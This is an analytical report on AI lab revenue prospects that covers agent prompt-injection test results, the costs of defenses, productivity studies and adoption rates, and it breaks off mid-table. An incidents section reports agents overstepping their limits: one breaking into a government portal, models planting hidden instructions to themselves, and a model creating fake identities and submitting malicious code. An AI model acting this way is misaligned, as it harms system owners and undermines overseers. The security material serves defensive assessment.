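Anthropic also reports tests in which the attacker learns from its failures. Gray Swan used earlier Claude models to train an automated attacker on the test scenarios, then ran it against newer ones. The browser test was easier for the model because it reused attacks that people had written against the older Opus 4.7.

| Fable 5.1 agent's task | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios with a successful attack, without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
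|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 10 of 110 | None of 110 |

Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated failures make getting caught more likely. The success rate per attempt is also lower than the table might suggest, at 13% for the stronger coding attacker with safeguards on.

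The stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Anthropic passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter suspects that it involves hacking, which happened for about 64% of requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Customers use both models under this arrangement, though, so a safeguard against hacking requests has left them more exposed to attacks like these.

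The browser result is encouraging, but it can't show that the milestone has been met. With no successes in 110 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7% (at 95% confidence), and supporting a claim of under 1% would take about 300 scenarios without a success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests doesn't establish reliability.

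Computer use has improved the most. In February, an attacker with 200 tries beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Those percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 cases, so Anthropic apparently used as many cases as in September. With safeguards on, the attacker's odds of success fell eightfold in seven months. At that pace, the success rate would reach the 1% threshold around the middle of 2027. But 14 cases are too few to measure a 1% rate, and attackers also improve. The stronger coding attacker raised Fable 5.1's failure rate per attempt from 9% to 57% with no change to the model.

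Tests by security companies mostly show worse security, though these companies profit from selling protection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, found successful attacks on the frontier models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A rating of 100 agents in commercial use found that only 11% withstood a single hostile document, and that coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed (Tech Times, *AI Agents Fail Security Test*, 2026). In July, four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026).

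OpenAI's models resist attacks typed directly into a chat much better than attacks hidden in outside content. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports this pattern for GPT-5.6. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones. An agent that reads email is exposed to indirect attacks, and a failure rate of nearly 3% per attempt is far too high if attackers can keep trying.

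### What the defenses cost

Labs train models to follow the user and ignore commands in the material they read. This is the easiest defense for customers because it needs no extra steps. But office work often involves following other people's instructions. An agent that ignored every request in an email couldn't help a customer who wrote to change a delivery date. Training on more attacks can also leave agents easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

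Filters inspect incoming material or outgoing actions. Anthropic's filters on incoming material cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 57% to 13%, but made no difference to Fable 5.1 in the computer-use test. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that a small filter misses attacks that only a more capable model can decode, while a filter as capable as the main model slows every request and uses more tokens. The customer pays for those tokens, or the lab accepts a lower margin.

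Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when the model is fooled. If a payment agent can pay only bank accounts that a person has already approved, a false invoice can't make it send money anywhere new. A limit like this takes away little usefulness when the job is predictable. David C relays a broader rule, that an agent reading someone's material should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading email from the public would then lose access to private files and most of its tools. One person who proposed such a rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record.

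Human approval uses up a larger share of the time an agent saves when the job is short. A one-minute approval takes half the time saved on a two-minute job, before the lab earns anything, while twenty such approvals take about 4% of the time saved on an eight-hour job. People who approve hundreds of actions a day probably also stop reading them carefully.

The most promising designs prevent untrusted data from deciding which steps an agent takes. One model sees only the user's request and fixes the steps in advance. Another reads the untrusted document but can only fill in values such as an amount or a date, so text in the document can change a value but can't add a step. No attacks succeeded against one recent version on its benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026). On another benchmark, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage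 points lower than that of agents with individual safeguards. For the eight-hour, $600 job in the earlier example, that would cost a customer about $19 per job on average.

That would be a good trade-off if it held for ordinary office work. Such a design suits invoices and refunds well, but I doubt the trade-off holds for open-ended jobs, such as dealing with whatever came in overnight, where the next step depends on what the last document contained.

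### Incidents that buyers have noticed

Agents have also exceeded their authority without any attacker's help. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The government didn't learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), but he called the direct effects minor. A company deciding whether to trust a supplier may care more about the three-month delay in disclosure than about which files the agent reached.

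By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, picked out one that resembles a prompt injection. When a long job fills a model's working memory, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. OpenAI found that some models planted instructions to themselves in these summaries during training. Permission rules based on who wrote a text would miss these instructions because the agent wrote them.

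During a July evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic called the behavior severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating both companies. It sent them demands for documents on October 14, as first reported by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the labs promised with what happened. Anthropic has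 said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

These events haven't visibly reduced sales. Anthropic's run rate jumped in October, after the Medicare breach became public, and the weak reception of GPT-6.2 reportedly caused OpenAI's autumn stall.

### What officials and buyers want before they delegate

The NCSC advises companies to assume that some attacks will succeed. David C tells them to limit what a hijacked agent could do, with ordinary software rules rather than relying on the model, and to keep logs that would reveal an attack in progress. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He ties these steps to a security standard from ETSI, a European standards body, so they could easily appear in purchasing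 requirements.

Security expert Bruce Schneier said in August 2025 that no agent working with untrusted material was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, but the September coding results suggest that he is still right about determined attackers.

Corporate security teams can at least compare suppliers now. VentureBeat says they can base purchasing decisions on the attack rates Anthropic publishes. If attacks succeed 1% of the time against one model and 24% of the time against another, a bank has a strong reason to pay more for the first. This could protect Anthropic's prices in office work, where several models otherwise perform about equally well.

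Insurance against attacks would be harder to arrange than insurance against ordinary mistakes. An insurer can cover accidents that affect a few customers at a time, but one successful malicious message could affect thousands of customers using the same model on the same day. Insurers would probably respond by setting low limits on each claim or requiring human approval.

### Does insecurity block revenue?

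Coding suggests that agents can earn revenue before they are secure. Coding agents have some of the worst measured results against adaptive attackers, yet they earn the two labs about $30 billion a year. Most of what a coding agent reads comes from the customer's own files, and an engineer can review or undo its changes. Anthropic even lets software, rather than the user, decide by default which of Claude Code's actions are safe.

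| Work | Private data | Untrusted content | Power to act | What a careful buyer could delegate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding on the company's own software | Yes | Some | Yes, mostly reversible | Whole tasks, with review before release |
| Documents made from the user's files | Yes | Little | Little | Whole drafts |
| Research on the public web | No | Yes | No | Whole searches |
| Customer service | Some | Yes | Small refunds | Requests under a fixed spending limit |
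| Email, insurance claims and payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preparation, with a person approving each action |

Insecurity costs the labs money on the work in the last row. If a third of the non-coding business revenue in their targets depends on such work and buyers refuse to delegate any of it, Anthropic would lose about $25 billion in 2028, or 13% of its target, and OpenAI would lose $33 billion to $70 billion in 2030, or 9% to 20%. The one-third share is a guess, and the losses would probably be smaller, because buyers would still pay something for agents that prepare the work and leave the final step to a person.

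A rough calculation also suggests that many large firms would accept the risk. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. A firm whose agents save 1,000 employees 20 hours a year each, at $45 an hour, gains $900,000 a year. Ignoring the price of the agents, that gain exceeds the expected loss unless they add more than a 15% chance of such a breach each year. A firm with 50 employees gains $45,000 and can tolerate less than a 1% added chance, if a breach would cost it as much. Small firms have less to steal, so their real tolerance is probably higher, but they also have fewer people who can set limits on an agent.

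Weak security therefore seems more likely to reduce office revenue than to block it, at least for Anthropic's 2028 target. OpenAI faces more risk because it needs more non-coding revenue and its advertising business would benefit from agents that shop on websites run by strangers. A single very costly attack on a bank or hospital could change this, since buyers who now accept a small risk might withdraw agents' permissions all at once.

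## Do benchmark gains show up as higher productivity at work?

Benchmark gains reach the workplace, but they shrink at each step from the test to the economy. Programmers who use recent coding agents seem to merge a quarter to a half more code than they otherwise would. A survey of finance chiefs implies that AI raised output per worker at American firms by only about 0.6% in 2025, and US output per hour is growing at its long-run average rate.

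### How a large gain becomes a small one

Claims about AI and productivity often confuse four quantities. A test score is the share of test tasks that AI does acceptably. Time saved is how much less time a person needs for a task, counting the time she spends prompting the AI and checking its work. Output per worker is what one person produces in a set period, such as a month, and it can rise just because she works longer hours. Output per hour is everything a firm or country produces divided by all the hours worked there, including those of people whose jobs AI hasn't changed.

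Suppose drafting takes 25% of an analyst's time, and AI improves enough for her to draft twice as fast. The rest of her work takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 12.5% less time.

| Quantity | Assumption | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | AI passes 80% of drafting tests instead of 40% | Doubles |
| Time spent drafting | She drafts twice as fast | 50% less |
| Time for the whole job | Drafting is 25% of it | 12.5% less |
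| Her output per hour | She fills the saved time with more of the same work | 14.3% more |
| Her firm's output per hour | A third of the firm's hours go to jobs like hers | 4.3% more |
| The country's output per hour | A quarter of all hours are in firms like hers | 1% more |

If the last gain took three years to arrive, it would add about 0.35 percentage points a year to national growth.

In general, if AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast, the job takes this fraction of its old time:

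1 − s × (1 − 1/k)

Drafting takes 25% of the analyst's time, so drafting ten times as fast would save her 22.5%, and even instant drafting would save only 25%. Higher scores on work that AI already does therefore save less and less additional time, and large productivity gains require AI to take over more parts of the job. The gain also shrinks if the firm has no more analysis to sell, or if she spends the saved hours on something less useful.

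### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known trial found lower productivity with AI. In a study for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on mature software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

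The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight. But the developers' estimate afterwards was off by 39 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

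METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the trial had started to lose the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to record their time.

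A reanalysis partly supports METR's suspicion. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates exclude the tasks that developers kept out of the experiment. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The 2025 slowdown is probably out of date, and the second trial is weak evidence of the size of the current gain.

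### Programmers in companies

The largest gains come from short, standard tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, without first having to understand anyone else's code. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code, were about 56% faster, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

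Gains were smaller in ordinary work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random subset of their developers a coding assistant, which again only suggested code. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

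Coding agents can write whole changes to a program, and the best studies of them count merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the program's owners have accepted. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent, from January to April 2026. It used engineers who never adopted either agent to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. Adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

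The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be noise. In an earlier study, open-source projects that adopted Cursor lost their speed advantage within about two months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also ran the analysis with a fake start date in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected. But engineers chose whether to adopt, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

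The largest measured gain comes from a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target in the tenth month.

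AI explains only part of the increase. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 46% gain to AI. Two stricter methods give estimates of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although they probably understate a gain that builds up with use. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. Pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work to hit the target.

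| Study | People and period | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers, early 2025 | Random draw for each task | 19% more time |
| METR | 57 developers, from August 2025 | Random draw for each task | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Random access to a coding assistant | 26% more tasks |
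| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, January to April 2026 | Adopters against a prediction based on non-adopters | 24% more merged pull requests |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company, to April 2026 | Each developer before and after adopting AI | 46% more pull requests |

Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. But *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites broader data from the analytics firm Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request were growing several times faster than individual output by May 2026. He and colleagues warn that their company, which set no limits on AI spending, is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

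### Customer support and legal work

The evidence is clearer in customer support, where companies can count how many problems each employee solves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a large company that gave its support staff an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare staff who had it with staff still waiting for it. The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by about 14% in an early version of the study, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and by 15% in the 2025 version, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). Less experienced staff gained the most, and fewer people quit.

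*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which the weakest fifth of support agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%. This suggests that such an assistant mostly passes on what good employees already know, so its benefit is limited in a team of experts. These studies covered AI that helps a person answer. An AI agent that resolves the request alone could save far more, though quality problems have already led some companies to bring back human staff.

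Experiments in professional writing show bigger gains on individual tasks. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* describes a legal experiment in which AI tools raised quality points per minute by 34% to 140%, depending on the tool and the task. A lawyer's output over a year would rise by much less, because she also spends time with clients, in court and waiting for other people.

### What firms and payroll records show

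The most careful study of payroll records found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, such as marketing and software, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved 3% of their time on average. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

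Payroll records don't directly measure output, though. According to the researchers' summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 85% of users spent the saved time on other job tasks. If those tasks were as valuable as the old ones, output per hour rose by about 3% while pay and hours stayed the same, and the employer kept the gain. The records also end in December 2024, before agents could do much office work or coding.

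Some employers may be hiring fewer young people. In the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). That could mean AI now does some junior work, but interest rates and a general hiring slump could have had the same effect. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs didn't come from firms that had adopted AI.

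Executives report little effect so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, those surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

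American finance chiefs are somewhat more positive. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 senior finance executives how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment, and used the answers to calculate AI's effect on productivity. The estimated gain was about 0.6% in 2025. The executives' expectations implied 1.8% for 2026, with more than 2% in finance and high-skill services.

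When asked directly how much AI had raised productivity, the same executives gave higher figures. Baslandze and colleagues think some of the benefit, such as better quality, hasn't shown up in revenue yet. METR's results with developers suggest another reason, that people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Either way, the milestone of a typical firm measuring higher output per hour within three months still looks some way off.

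### Why the national figure can't settle it

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is also the average annual rate since 1947. It is faster than the 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

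If AI is adding 0.6 points a year, as the finance chiefs' answers for 2025 imply, then growth without it would be 1.5%, the same as the earlier rate. But AI could equally be adding nothing, and growth could have recovered for other reasons. Nobody can observe what the economy would have done without AI, and the bureau lists other influences on output per hour, including investment, management, workers' skills and how fully firms use their equipment. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the faster growth began before most firms used AI. It also suggests that weak hiring may be holding productivity back.

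The figures are also noisy. From early 2024 to mid-2026, yearly growth in the slightly broader business sector ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%, a spread twice as large as the possible AI effect. Quarterly rates vary much more. Nonfarm output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026 by the first estimate and 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so optimists and skeptics can each cite a quarter that supports their view.

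The data make a very large effect unlikely. If AI had added two percentage points to growth over the past year, everything else in the economy would have added almost nothing.

### Which explanations hold up?

Old models explain much of the most discouraging evidence. The slowdown METR found, the Danish records and most of the three years that executives looked back on came before today's agents, and the studies from 2026 find larger gains. Better models may not fully explain the larger gains. He et al. couldn't separate the effect of any one model release, and they found that the gain grew with experience, from 51% three months after a developer adopted AI to 99% after nine months. If experience does increase the gain, some of the benefit of today's models will arrive late, and firms will also need time to reorganize.

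Test tasks also differ from paid work. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code. In code from before 2022, the gain was only 12%, which could be due to chance. Many companies depend on old code like this, and few benchmarks resemble it. This mismatch probably explains much of the gap between test scores and time saved, as it does for the work-based tests.

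The need to check work limits how much of the saved time becomes finished work. When the company's developers doubled their output, the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and by the end AI reviewed 84%. A hospital or bank might not accept less human review, and in that case its reviewers' capacity would limit its output.

Counts of pull requests and people's own estimates probably overstate productivity gains, while METR's second trial probably understates them. Revenue figures also don't include improvements in quality that customers don't pay extra for.

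The simplest explanation for weak productivity gains across whole firms and countries is that people still use AI for little of their work. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their output during that time, it would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Progress on longer tasks and computer use could lead people to use AI for more of their work, so those milestones matter more for revenue than a few more points on a test of short documents.

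### Can revenue keep growing without measurable gains?

Companies have bought technology for years without clear evidence that it raised productivity. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and firms kept buying computers. Fortune (2026) draws a parallel with AI, citing a Financial Times analysis that found 374 of the S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on earnings calls, most of them in entirely positive terms.

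At current prices, a $900 subscription for the $90,000 office worker in the earlier example pays for itself if it raises productivity by 1%, a gain few firms could detect in their accounts. The 1.4% gain that executives expect over three years would cover a $900 subscription for every employee, but not a $9,000 one.

The revenue targets are also small compared with the value of knowledge work. Anthropic's business revenue in 2028 and OpenAI's in 2030 would total $370 billion to $485 billion, about 1% of the $40 trillion a year that Anthropic attributes to knowledge work. If customers wanted two dollars of benefit for each dollar they paid, AI would have to raise the value of that work by about 2% by 2030, or half a percentage point a year. National statistics might never show a gain that small clearly, so flat productivity figures wouldn't prove that the targets can't be met.

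Companies that spend heavily on AI will want better evidence, because the sums are large enough to be worth checking. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times, so AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. At $75 an hour, an engineer costs about $11,250 a month, so the company needs a real gain of about 8% to break even. It probably gets that on new code, but the 12% gain on old code leaves little margin once it counts the extra reviewing.

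Good results don't guarantee that a lab keeps the customer either. Soon after Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study period ended, Microsoft announced internally that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licenses and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. The researchers had measured a 25% gain in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to prefer its own product.

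AI is easier to cancel than a computer system. Baslandze and colleagues found that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones, so a finance chief who sees no benefit can cut much of the budget at the next renewal. Workers would resist, since many of the developers METR studied wouldn't give up AI for half their tasks even when paid. Anthropic could probably get to 2028 on that enthusiasm and on gains that customers believe in but can't measure precisely. To hit its 2030 target, OpenAI has to get through more renewals at much higher spending, and by then large customers will probably have worked out what they are getting for the money.

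## How long do organizations take to put AI to use, and can better AI shorten the delay?

Firms seem to take three months to two years to go from first trying AI to relying on it. Better AI could shorten the time they spend preparing data and reorganizing work, but it would do much less to shorten the wait for approvals. This integration lag, the delay between AI being able to do a task and organizations using it for that task, matters most for Anthropic, whose target year starts in thirteen months.

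### Where the time goes

For example, an insurer that wants an agent to prepare claims must first give it access to records in several systems. The purchase may have to wait for next year's budget. Security staff and lawyers review the agent, which takes longer the more it is allowed to do. Managers then have to decide who checks its work and who handles unusual cases. Employees need training, and someone has to accept responsibility for mistakes.

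Evidence on how long each step takes is patchy. OpenAI's engineers spend several months to several years with a customer, connecting data and redesigning procedures, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. For approvals, a demanding case is FedRAMP, the US government's security review of cloud services, which has traditionally taken a year or more. For training, developers gained about twice as much from AI after nine months as after three, He and colleagues found.

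Liability law changes more slowly. The European Union's new product liability directive, which explicitly covers software, applies from December 9, 2026, more than four years after the European Commission proposed it.

Nobody seems to have measured how long staff resistance lasts, but it may be a smaller obstacle than managers expect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms last winter, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some employees evidently adopted AI before their employers did. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 83% of workers in jobs exposed to AI used chatbots when their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% when it didn't.

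Official surveys don't follow trials through to working systems, so figures for that step come from weaker sources. The research firm Gartner reported in 2024 that 48% of AI projects reached production (regular use), and that getting there from a prototype took eight months on average. The well-known 95% failure rate from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, includes organizations that never ran a trial. Of the organizations surveyed, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had tried one and 5% had one in production, so about a quarter of those that tried a tool put it into production. The quickest mid-sized firms took about 90 days to do so, and large firms took nine months or more. Project NANDA's sample was small, and both reports predate today's agents.

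### How many firms use AI

Mere use is spreading fast.

| Country | Firms covered | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | More than 10 employees | 42% | 59% |
| Finland | 10 or more employees | 38% | 55% |
| Netherlands | 2 or more employees | 18% | 41% (provisional) |
| Germany | 10 or more employees | 26% | 37% |
| United States | All employers | 17.3% (mid-November) | 25.0% (early November) |

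The Danish figures come from B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026) and the Dutch ones from Telecompaper's *Dutch business AI use more than doubles to 41% in 2026* (2026), both of which report official statistics. The Finnish figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) and the German ones from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Dutch growth came mostly from text generation. The share of firms using AI for this rose from 8% to 28%, according to CBS's *AI-gebruik bedrijven ruim verdubbeld, sterkste toename in mkb* (2026). The latest figure for the whole European Union is 20.0% for 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021 (data.europa.eu).

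The American numbers, which Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates from Census data, look low partly because the Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks and includes the smallest employers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, averaged over six surveys to early October, compared with about 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. The bureau has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order, but the overall result hardly changed.

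In late 2023, firms overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. They expected use to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Firms may now be underestimating their pace of adoption. In the surveys up to May 2026, no more than 23% expected to be using AI six months later (U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)), but 25.0% were using it by November.

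Other measures run much higher because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the workforce worked for an employer that used AI in some way. The figures differ mainly because large firms are few but employ most people. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in the payments company Ramp's index paid for AI in September 2026, but these are Ramp's own customers. In Germany, *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from the technology trade association Bitkom, puts the share of firms using AI at 57%, twenty points above the official figure. Nine in ten of the firms Bitkom surveyed still see themselves as only at the beginning with AI.

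### Use is wide but shallow

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that last winter, 57% of the American firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. Allen reports that 12% of workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, less than a third of those who used it at all. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study, who used AI for 1.5 hours a week, were not unusual.

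This shallow use leaves the labs a lot of room to sell more to firms that already pay. The share of American employers using AI grew by 45% in the past year. If it kept that pace and each firm's spending stayed the same, revenue would grow by 45% a year, but Anthropic needs about 75%. To close that gap, the average firm using AI would also have to spend about 21% more each year. New adopters are probably smaller than existing ones, so established customers would have to increase their spending by more than that.

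### The precedent of the electric motor

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used factory electrification to explain why computers were taking so long to raise productivity. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly two more decades for their share to pass half.

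A steam-powered factory ran on one engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners first swapped the steam engine for a large electric motor and left the shafts in place, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, with machines in the order the work required, and one breakdown no longer stopped the whole factory. But this layout usually required a new building, and few owners would abandon a plant that still worked. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

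In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe how productivity can be mismeasured while firms adopt a new technology. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to develop new procedures for AI for two years. Its sales fall by perhaps 5% and its accounts show no new asset, so its measured productivity drops even though it is investing. When the procedures start to raise output without extra workers, the figures overstate productivity growth. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, like a J. For computers, the economists estimated that counting these hidden investments would make the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% higher than the official measure.

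Some of today's weak productivity gains may be this kind of dip. But people could also use the J-curve to excuse any technology that doesn't work, because a disappointing year looks the same whether firms are investing or the technology is failing. Much of the shallow use in the surveys involves no reorganization, and firms that haven't made that investment can't expect it to pay off later.

AI sold over the internet should spread faster than electric motors did. A firm can start with a credit card and no building work, and an improved model reaches every customer on the day the lab releases it. A firm's existing software is the closest equivalent to the old steam plant. Statistics Finland reports that 63% of Finnish firms run an enterprise resource planning system, which combines orders, stock and accounts, and few will replace one just to suit an AI agent. Frequent releases also create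 work, since a careful customer has to test each new model before trusting it.

### Would a more capable system need less reorganization?

Firms rarely redesign their procedures for a new remote employee. They give her a laptop and some accounts, and she reads the files, learns who knows what, and asks when something is unclear. An AI agent with more ability than the job requires could fit in the same way. It would learn the firm's unwritten rules from old emails or by asking, so nobody would have to write them down first.

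In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used this argument to predict a sudden jump in adoption. He expected an AI "drop-in remote worker" to arrive before firms finished the tedious work of fitting weaker models into their business. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in December 2025 and called slow diffusion an excuse for abilities that AI still lacks. He argued that if AI matched people, firms would find it easier to bring in than new staff, because it could read all their files within minutes.

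A made-up example shows roughly what such ability would be worth. Two systems each save a customer $1 million a year after paying for the AI. The weaker one needs $2 million of process redesign over 18 months, and the stronger one $200,000 over two months.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
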